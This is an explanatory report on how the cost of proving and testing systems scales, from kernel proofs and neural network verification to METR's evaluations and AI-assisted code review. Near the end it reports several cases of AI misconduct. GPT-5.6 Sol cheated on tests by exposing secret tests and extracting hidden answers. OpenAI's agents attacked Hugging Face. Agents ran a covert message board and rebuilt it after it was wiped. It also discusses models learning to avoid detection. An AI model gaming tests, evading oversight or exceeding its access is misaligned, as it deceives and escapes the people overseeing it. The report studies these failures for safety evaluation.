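Suppose AI makes proof 30 times cheaper at every system size. If cost grows linearly with size, the same budget covers a system 30 times as large. If cost grows as size to the power of 1.2, the system can be 17 times as large, and if it grows as the square of size, only 5.5 times. So even a large constant-factor saving wouldn't make proof affordable for systems of every size.

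AI could plausibly lower the exponent for human effort. In the earlier example of a kernel with ten operations and ten invariants, doubling both numbers quadruples the number of small proofs. If agents write all of these proofs, people only have to specify the operations and state the invariants, 20 statements at first and 40 after doubling. Human effort would then grow linearly with the kernel's size, while computing time would still grow with its square.

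The xv6 project has about 190 lines of agent-written proof and specification per line of code, ten times seL4's ratio of proof to code, but it took far less human work than seL4. The length of a proof is therefore no longer a good guide to the human effort behind it, and that effort may not grow quadratically even if proof length does.

But Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent much of their time on decisions that affected large parts of the kernel. If a larger system needs more such decisions per line, human effort will still grow faster than the code. Computing time could also become a problem, since agents have to wait for the checker and each rebuild takes longer as the proof grows.

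De Moura claims, without giving data, that the advantage of verified components over tested ones grows superlinearly with the size of the system, because engineers can combine verified components without introducing new faults. In xv6, the code that prints kernel messages and the code that prints users' output each had a valid proof, but each proof assumed that its code had sole control of the same device. The combined proof failed, which exposed a real bug that someone still had to fix.

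One finished kernel can't show how effort grows with size. With the researchers' session records, one could compare prompts and agent time for small and large parts of xv6, but the lemma studies of seL4 showed that parts of one kernel aren't independent systems. A proper test would have the same team use the same model on several kernels of very different sizes and record the human hours for each.

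## Can a neural network be proved correct as a kernel was?

Researchers can prove narrow properties of small neural networks. They have proved that a network for avoiding aircraft collisions never reports a clear path when another plane is close and on a collision course. Nobody has proved anything like seL4's functional correctness for a large language model. Such models are far bigger than the networks that verification tools can handle, and nobody has written a specification of how they should behave. AI provers may help with the size, but people would still have to decide what they want from a model.

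### What a proof about a network covers

After training, a neural network is a fixed calculation. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The weights and similar constants are the network's parameters. In the networks that researchers verify most often, the function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise.

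The usual theorem states that the output stays within some bound for every input in some region. The region might contain every version of one photograph in which no colour value has changed by more than 1 part in 255, and the bound might require "cat" to keep the highest score. The theorem covers all of these versions, including ones nobody would think to test, but it doesn't cover any other photograph.

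Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose output is their sum. The output is simply the size of x, so it never exceeds 1. A tool can try to prove this in several ways:

| Method | Reasoning | Proved maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Each hidden unit is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Splitting | If x is positive, only the first unit is on and the output is x. If x is negative, only the second is on and the output is −x | 1 |
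| Straight lines | The first unit is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2, so x cancels in the sum | 1 |

Interval bounds are quick to compute layer by layer, but they don't account for the two units being unable to both reach 1 for the same x. Straight-line bounds include how each unit depends on the input, but they also become inaccurate in a deep network because every layer adds some slack.

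Splitting is exact because once a tool has fixed which units are on, the network reduces to linear formulas, and a standard method called linear programming can determine whether any input violates the bound. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so the best tools start with straight lines and split on a unit only where the bound is too weak. Each split makes the lines more accurate in both halves, so a tool can often finish one half without splitting it again.

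### The aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which none is known.

Verifying a neural network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has many clues of the form "A or B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − C) gives 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is, and it needs only one ReLU. A network can compute this formula for every clue, with a few more units to detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Finding out whether any input of 0s and 1s makes all the formulas give 1 is then the same as solving the puzzle.

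Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and outputs advice on whether to turn. It has 300 ReLU units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of active and inactive units. As with state explosion in chips, most of these patterns don't need to be checked separately. The method lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into active and inactive cases only for units that need repeated repairs.

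This was enough to prove that a network always reports a clear path if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never reports one if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier tools built for the purpose had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. In 2026, they ran 13 tools on 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table shows how the best tool did on some of the problem sets. A dash means the report doesn't list the size.

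| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Recognising images, short time limit | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Recognising images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
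| Generating pictures of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Recognising images, trained to be easy to verify | – | – | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The original checks on the aircraft networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now complete all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check.

The number of parameters alone isn't a good guide to difficulty. The picture generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a tool can divide the range of inputs into small pieces. The networks for 100 categories are much smaller, but a fifth of their problems remained unsolved because thousands of colour values can vary at once. These shares don't predict how often a tool would succeed on an ordinary image, since the designers of that set removed the problems a simple method could prove.

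The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, but almost a third of those problems concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters.

The largest network in the competition recognises images and has 138 million parameters. Some of the problems set for it allow only one pixel to change. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained to prove seL4 lemmas is about 50 times as large, though it is small for a language model. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

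For transformers, the kind of network behind language models, the gap is far wider. The competition's two dedicated transformer networks have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Zhang and colleagues' model is about 90,000 times as large. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the same transformers and the same largest network, so the competition's upper limits didn't rise in a year. The team behind NeuralSAT, one of the competing tools, is working on a method for large GPT models.

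Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. One design in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly when its developers trained it to withstand changes of 2 parts in 255, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee the answer for 66.0 per cent. When they trained the same design for changes of 8 parts in 255, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

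Verifying such networks is also slow. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, so it ran for about 35 days on those problems alone. It failed on 6.6 per cent of the problems for one network design and 14.3 per cent for a wider version of that design.

### Trusting the verifier

VNN-COMP has no counterpart to Isabelle's small proof checker. It doesn't yet require tools to produce a proof that another program could check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. If a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers can check it by running the network on it. If a tool reports that a property holds, they mostly depend on another tool finding a counterexample if the result is wrong. They also include problems designed to expose mistakes, such as logic puzzles with known answers.

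Verifiers do make mistakes. NeuralSAT came fourth, but 94 of its results were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck came a close second and had no such results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, so AI can already help to write a competitive verifier. But if such a tool wrongly reported a proof for a network that no other tool could handle, the mistake might go unnoticed.

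Rounding causes another problem. Many of the algorithms treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and different machines may round differently. If an output is extremely close to the bound, the same input may satisfy the property on one machine and violate it on another.

### The missing specification

The specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines. The properties of the aircraft networks are much shorter, and people can write them down because each input has a physical meaning, such as speed. But nobody can define a cat in terms of colour values, so researchers take a photograph that a person has labelled and require that tiny changes to it don't alter the network's answer. The resulting theorem doesn't cover new photographs of cats, which are what users care about.

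Language is harder still. One VNN-COMP problem set concerns chatbots that should say they are AIs when asked. Its designers took questions such as "are you a robot?", generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew a box around each question's variants. The tools have to prove that a small network classifies every point in each box as this kind of question.

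This method gives a precise property, but a user can phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and recognising the question doesn't guarantee an honest answer.

Nobody has even a rough formal version of the requirement that a model "acts as its users and developers intend". AI companies publish documents in English about how their models should behave, but these rely on words such as "harmful" and "honest", which no program can apply reliably to every reply. Developers could train another network to judge replies and use its verdicts as the specification. A proof would then show only that the model meets that specification, including where the verdicts are wrong.

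Narrow rules are easier to state, but they often fail to capture what the developer wants. A developer could specify that a model never prints a certain password, and the model could still spell it backwards. Clarke and colleagues doubted that anyone could know when the requirements for even an ordinary program were complete, and a model that can discuss anything has far more ways to comply with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

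The seL4 team didn't get its specification right at first, and made hundreds of changes during the proof. AI developers could perhaps work the same way, using each counterexample to improve their specifications. But the seL4 team could usually tell whether the code or the specification was wrong, because they knew what the kernel was for. With a language model, users and developers may disagree about whether a reply is a fault.

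### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

The seL4 team could find invariants because they had designed the kernel. Training sets a network's weights without anyone choosing them, so anyone trying to prove something about the network has no design to start from. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover one by working out from the weights how a network gets its answers.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding how a model works internally makes proofs about it shorter. They trained very small single-layer transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

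The most obvious proof is to run the model on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof soon becomes too long as the lists grow. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten.

A transformer of this kind can solve the task by giving the largest number the most attention, meaning the most influence on the output, and then copying it. Someone who knows this can check the two steps separately. Only 2,016 pairs of different numbers need checking to show that the larger number in each pair gets more attention, however long the list is. The proof must also show that the difference in attention is large enough and that the model copies each number correctly.

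*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and computes a provable lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still valid but weak.

Shorter proofs usually give weaker guarantees because they have to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and 30 small unexplained effects can each raise or lower that lead by up to 0.4 points. If the effects are independent, they mostly cancel and rarely add up to more than 4 points. But the proof must allow for all 30 lowering the lead at once, by 12 points in total, so it can't rule out a mistake. Gross and colleagues consider the build-up of such patternless errors a key obstacle.

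They found that a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound, so the bound is a useful test of the explanation. They say their evidence that understanding shortens proofs is preliminary. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and their models lacked several components that language models have.

They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. That might scale better, but it would give up the certainty of a proof, which matters especially when someone is searching for inputs that make the model fail. *Evaluating Explanations* presents the method as a way to assess explanations and cites two later papers that use it, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Assessing explanations is a more modest goal than certifying a language model, and probably more realistic for now.

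### Proving the system around the model

Another approach is to leave the network unproved and check what it produces. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that people should control powerful AI by building systems that provably meet human requirements, with AI finding the proofs. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks a proof that an action meets the specification. A gatekeeper lets an AI system's proposal go ahead only if it comes with a valid proof.

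Electricity grids show why this can take much less computation. In one VNN-COMP problem set, tools must determine whether a neural network's proposed power flows stay close enough to the grid's physical limits for every pattern of demand in some range. To prove that they do, a tool has to analyze the whole neural network. A gatekeeper only has to put one proposal into the grid's equations and check whether any line is overloaded. That check doesn't depend on how the neural network arrived at the proposal or how many parameters it has.

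Systems that act continuously also need a guarantee about the future. Suppose a controller steers a drone towards a target. If someone finds a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and at least a tenth smaller after every step, the drone must approach the target. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. Finding one may be hard, but checking it is much easier. Ammann wants AI to search for such functions and a small trusted program to check them. She sets this out in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme she directs at the British funding agency ARIA.

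VNN-COMP includes a problem of this kind, with a network of only 275 parameters. The problem replaces the equations for the drone's motion with a small network trained to imitate them, because that makes verification easier. The resulting proof therefore applies to a drone that moves as the small network predicts, and someone still has to show that real drones move that way.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

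Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things, and that even if they did, people couldn't measure the starting conditions precisely enough to get strong guarantees. He finds it puzzling that advocates of proof have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have known about for decades.

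Better measurement alone can't solve the problem he raises. If an error doubles every two days, an error of 0.1 per cent grows to about 100 per cent in 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only another 20 days.

Biology is probably the hardest case. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of everything it could do in the human body, and researchers don't know what much of the body's RNA does.

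Supporters of the approach can reply that a safety proof doesn't need an exact model. If a car brakes from 20 metres per second and the friction coefficient between tyres and road is at least 0.3, the car stops within 68 metres, whatever the exact coefficient. Ammann wants models that can express such uncertainty, including cases where nobody can assign a probability. The programme also plans monitors that compare observations with the model while a system is running, and backup controllers that can take over.

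But on ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car needs 204 metres to stop. A monitor may detect the ice only when the car is already sliding. A cautious range helps with known uncertainty, but people still have to know what to include in it. That is a reasonable expectation for cars and power grids, where engineers have a lot of experience, but much less so for a new pathogen or the effects of a persuasive text on millions of readers.

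Dickson's objection still holds with more powerful AI provers, because making it easier to draw conclusions from a model doesn't make the model true. AI could also help scientists build better models, but the scientists would still have to test them against the world.

Dickson's argument is much weaker for software. A program runs on a machine that people designed to follow precise rules. Hardware sometimes breaks those rules, as the seL4 team found, but rarely enough that the proof is still very useful. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks a plan to build only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

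### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, is a large attempt to put these ideas into practice. It originally aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

Both parts of the plan have changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a phase in which a dedicated team would have developed AI for the programme. The programme's leaders would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because they expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the necessary abilities soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). They moved the phase's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof.

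Ammann, who took over the programme in 2026, also thinks early international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. ARIA has since opened another funding round, which closes on 31 October 2026, but it expects to support only a few projects and may support none.

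The change makes success more likely, because the programme will start where models of the world are most reliable. It also means these first projects won't do much to settle the dispute with Dickson. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and concedes that the programme's progress depends partly on the reliability and alignment of the AI systems that help with the proofs.

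One aim of the new projects is to contain AI agents, which avoids much of the specification problem. Engineers can state precisely which files and network connections an agent may use, and prove that the software around it enforces those limits, without specifying what the agent is trying to do. Software proved correct in this way could stop an agent from breaking into another machine, but not from giving its user a misleading report, because the agent has to be allowed to write reports.

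## Is testing AI systems becoming more expensive as they improve?

Testing the newest AI systems is becoming more expensive because they use more computing on each task and people need longer to check their work. But testing for a fixed level of ability gets roughly five to ten times cheaper every year. Nobody can prove that a language model won't give its user a misleading report, so developers have to test for such failures, and the rarer a failure must be, the more tests they need.

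### How many tests does a rare failure take?

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of all requests. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this probability falls to 0.05 when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a system passes that many tests without a failure, its developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p.

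| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

If the system fails once during testing, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000. If the developer then retrains the system to remove the fault, the count strictly has to restart from zero, because the earlier tests were run on a different system.

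The more people use a system, the rarer its failures have to be. One failure in 10,000 requests means 100 failures a day at a million requests a day, and 100,000 at a billion. If a system will handle N requests in its lifetime and its developer can accept k failures, the acceptable failure rate p is k/N, and the test takes 3N/k runs. A developer that can accept 100 failures therefore needs test runs equal to 3 per cent of the system's lifetime requests, and one that can accept only a single failure needs three times as many runs as lifetime requests.

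Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing can't show that life-critical software is reliable enough. Some of these systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing one for three billion hours would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also found that models that extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults still require too much testing.

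Running two separately written versions and comparing their answers doesn't solve the problem either. If each version fails once in 10,000 requests and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same request only once in 100 million. But confirming that rate directly would take 300 million tests, so the developer has to assume the failures are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that it is often impossible to demonstrate that the most critical software meets its requirements, and that this problem is more common than being unable to build the software. A system may therefore be reliable enough without anyone being able to show it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety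 level but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Tests that resemble real use

The 3/p rule works only if the tests are a random sample of the requests the system will receive in use. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 per cent of requests in one language and on none in other languages. If one test in 1,000 uses that language, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000, and the chatbot has a 74 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests. Its developer then launches it in a country where half of all requests are in that language. It fails on one request in 200 there, which is 50 times the rate of one in 10,000 that the tests seemed to rule out.

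People who try to make a system misbehave are a worse problem, because they choose their requests to cause failures. A developer can hire testers to imitate them, but the 3/p rule no longer gives a guarantee, and the test result depends on how inventive the testers are.

### Timing people on longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the abilities of AI agents by how long the tasks they can do take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the time an expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One task, described by Understanding AI, takes a programmer about eight hours. The programmer has to write custom graphics-chip code for a program that handles trade executions, while keeping the program's behavior the same.

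Measuring the best models requires tasks that are hard for them, and METR has struggled to keep up. In January 2026, its enlarged suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people an estimated eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. Passing or failing one of these changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. By February, METR considered the suite nearly saturated (METR, 2026), and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

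METR runs each task six times, but six runs of one task are much less informative than one run each of six different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, among tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

New long tasks are expensive partly because people have to do them. Suppose METR wants three successful attempts at each task and pays $100 an hour, an assumed wage. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), obtained 286 successful attempts from 558 on all but its shortest tasks, or almost two attempts for each success. The last column assumes the same ratio, and that failed attempts take as long as successful ones:

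| Length of task | Three successful attempts | Including failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $300 | about $590 |
| 16 hours | $4,800 | about $9,400 |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | $50,100 | about $98,000 |

The real cost would be higher, because METR also paid bonuses for success and speed, and because people probably fail more often on long tasks. Somebody also has to design each task and check that it works.

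The cost of timing people on a task is proportional to the task's length. In January, METR estimated that the length of the tasks models can do had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, tasks at the limit of the best model's ability become about seven times as long in a year, so timing three people on one costs about seven times as much.

METR can save money by estimating how long a task takes people, as it did for most of its long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to test the effect of uncertainty about human times. Including this uncertainty widens the ranges around models' horizons by 14 per cent, and accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Rough estimates of human times may therefore be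 good enough for measuring a trend, but they are a weak basis for a rule that depends on whether a particular model can do tasks of a given length.

METR has since added tasks that it estimates take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, so the limits of January to August no longer apply in the same form. The problem remains, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

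### Cheating and faulty tests

A more capable model can also find more ways to pass a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends enormously on how METR scores such attempts:

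| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Detecting cheating by AI systems takes human time. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs, and then several people review them. These checks, technical problems and repeated runs extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

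Tests can be faulty too. When METR revised its suite in January, it removed 15 of the 170 earlier tasks and updated another 53, 40 per cent in total. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, easy opportunities to cheat, or scoring mistakes, although for 13 tasks METR changed only the estimate of how long people take to complete them.

Faulty tests distort results more as systems become more reliable. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 300 different tasks, more than METR's whole January suite contains. If three of the 300 are impossible because of scoring mistakes, even a perfect system will appear to fail 1% of the time. METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon partly because the estimate would be sensitive to broken tasks and partly because it would require many more tasks.

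Testing could become even harder if models seem to behave better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model seemed to behave much better, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

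An investigation with that kind of access takes much longer. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, on the single question of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

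### What the computing costs

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running three well-known benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. These test scientific knowledge, competition mathematics and the ability to fix faults in real software. The cost of testing the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

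Testing can become more expensive even as the price of a given amount of text falls, because newer models produce much more text while working out an answer. If that price falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much text, the better score costs ten times as much as the earlier one did.

The difference matters a great deal when testing for rare failures. Suppose a test run costs $1 with today's best model, so 30,000 runs cost $30,000. If these trends continue for a year, testing a model of the same ability will cost $3,000 to $6,000, while testing the new best model will cost $90,000 to $540,000. A large AI company can easily afford that, but many university groups can't. Gundlach and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2024, when it cost about $3,000 per task for OpenAI to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost $90 million.

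These growth rates are rough because each benchmark has only five to seven data points for record-setting models. For the software benchmark, the estimated fall in the price of a fixed score is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen. Across all models in the dataset, the cost of a benchmark run stayed level or rose. The figures cover one run of each benchmark, but evaluators often do 8 to 16. The figures also leave out newer tests in which an agent works on a long task.

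### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programming offers the best evidence on what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. At most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

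The company reached the target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra checking went to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
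| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares and the growth in pull requests imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month. That fits the idea that human review had become the slow step. However, the company decided which pull requests to label, and the AI-written ones may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

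The study doesn't show that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and He and colleagues found no sign of extra bug fixes shortly after AI-written changes. But they didn't measure defects, service failures or how easy the code is to maintain, so they could have missed slow damage. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited use of the tools. Developers chose when to start using them, so the size of AI's effect is uncertain.

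The company responded much as chip makers do when their budgets don't keep up with the number of situations to check. It accepted less human attention for each change instead of expanding review in proportion to the code. Anyone who looked only at its spending on reviewers would underestimate how much more there was to check.

### Can AI do the checking?

Automated checking can save a lot of work. If a person needs five minutes to read each of 30,000 test results, the job takes 2,500 hours. If a program checks them first and wrongly flags 1 per cent, people have to read only those 300, which takes 25 hours. If the program also misses one failure in ten at random, the developer can make up for this by running about 3,300 more tests.

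Running more tests won't reveal a kind of failure that the grader always misses. This could easily happen if the grader and the tested system are similar models, since a false claim that convinces one may also convince the other. Butler and Finelli identified the same problem with separately written versions of a program, whose developers have to assume that the versions fail independently.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in their jobs. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Automatic tests may therefore be cheap partly because they leave out what is difficult to judge.

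Using AI to review code also creates some checking work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13 and 23 per cent let AI write review comments on its own. 89 per cent checked whether comments from AI tools were valid. The interviews suggest that developers used AI for reviewing because the number of pull requests was growing, though the survey can't establish the cause.

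Designing a good evaluation still seems to require people. In its November update, METR asked models to invent AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The cost of testing AI systems could soon change as AI does more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. They already succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, which is a form of checking. AI will probably take over most routine test runs and first readings of the results well before it can decide what to test or whether a strange result matters. If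 so, the cost of testing will depend increasingly on how many of these decisions people have to make.

### How much do AI companies spend on testing?

OpenAI says the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth accelerated after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Safety and alignment include much more than evaluation, and their share of research time can't be calculated from the growth rate alone. If time spent on everything else stayed constant, a 5 per cent share in January would have risen to 8.5 per cent by September, and a 20 per cent share to 31 per cent.

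Comparing AI companies with chip makers would require measuring how much of AI companies' staff time and computing goes to evaluation, because a company can replace human reviewers with more computing. Since 2007, chip surveys have measured how much project time goes to verification. Similar surveys of AI companies would show whether testing is becoming a larger part of their work.

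## Which lessons from chips and kernels carry over to AI?

Lessons from chips and kernels are useful for making an AI system easier to check, but they are weak evidence of how expensive the checking will become. Developers can copy seL4's small trusted core, at least for the software around a model, but not its designed structure. AI models can also recognise tests, a problem that chip makers don't face. Whether the burden of checking rises depends largely on how quickly AI makes checkers more productive.

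### The argument from precedent

People who expect checking to become a growing burden can argue as follows:

1. The effort of checking a system depends on how its parts interact, not only on how many parts it has.
2. More capable AI systems have more interactions that matter.
3. The labour available for checking grows more slowly than those interactions.
4. So the burden of checking rises as AI improves.

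Several authors hold at least part of this view. On a Siemens blog, Dan Yu argues that chips are growing more complex faster than verification is growing more productive, despite more investment. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warns that verifying a whole AI system may be too expensive or even impossible, and suggests proving components correct instead, especially hardware. Yoav Hollander, who helped create the standard method for testing chips, calls verification "the scarce, expensive part" in *When is misalignment just a bug*.

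*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. Its baseline is seL4 and similar systems, which expert teams spent years proving correct, and it argues that machine-checked proof becomes essential to productivity once AI does the work. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) also cites the 20 person-years spent on seL4 and predicts that AI will drastically reduce such effort.

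### Does the effort follow interactions?

The seL4 evidence supports this premise well, because the proof effort for a change depended more on the invariants it affected than on the amount of code.

Chip makers' spending tracks the number of interactions much less closely, because companies can leave more interactions unchecked. The premise is therefore about the effort needed to reach a given level of assurance, not about what companies will pay.

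### Do more capable systems have more interactions?

AI agents probably also pose risks in combination that their separate parts don't. An agent that can read private files but can't send anything won't leak them, and neither will an agent that can send messages but has no access to secrets. An agent with both abilities might. Agents can also affect each other, and 100 agents on one network form 4,950 pairs. Hollander's *V&V takes on pacing the frontier*, on the Foretellix CTO Blog, describes how OpenAI's agents ran a covert message board inside an internal software store from early May 2026. OpenAI wiped it in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it by another route within days.

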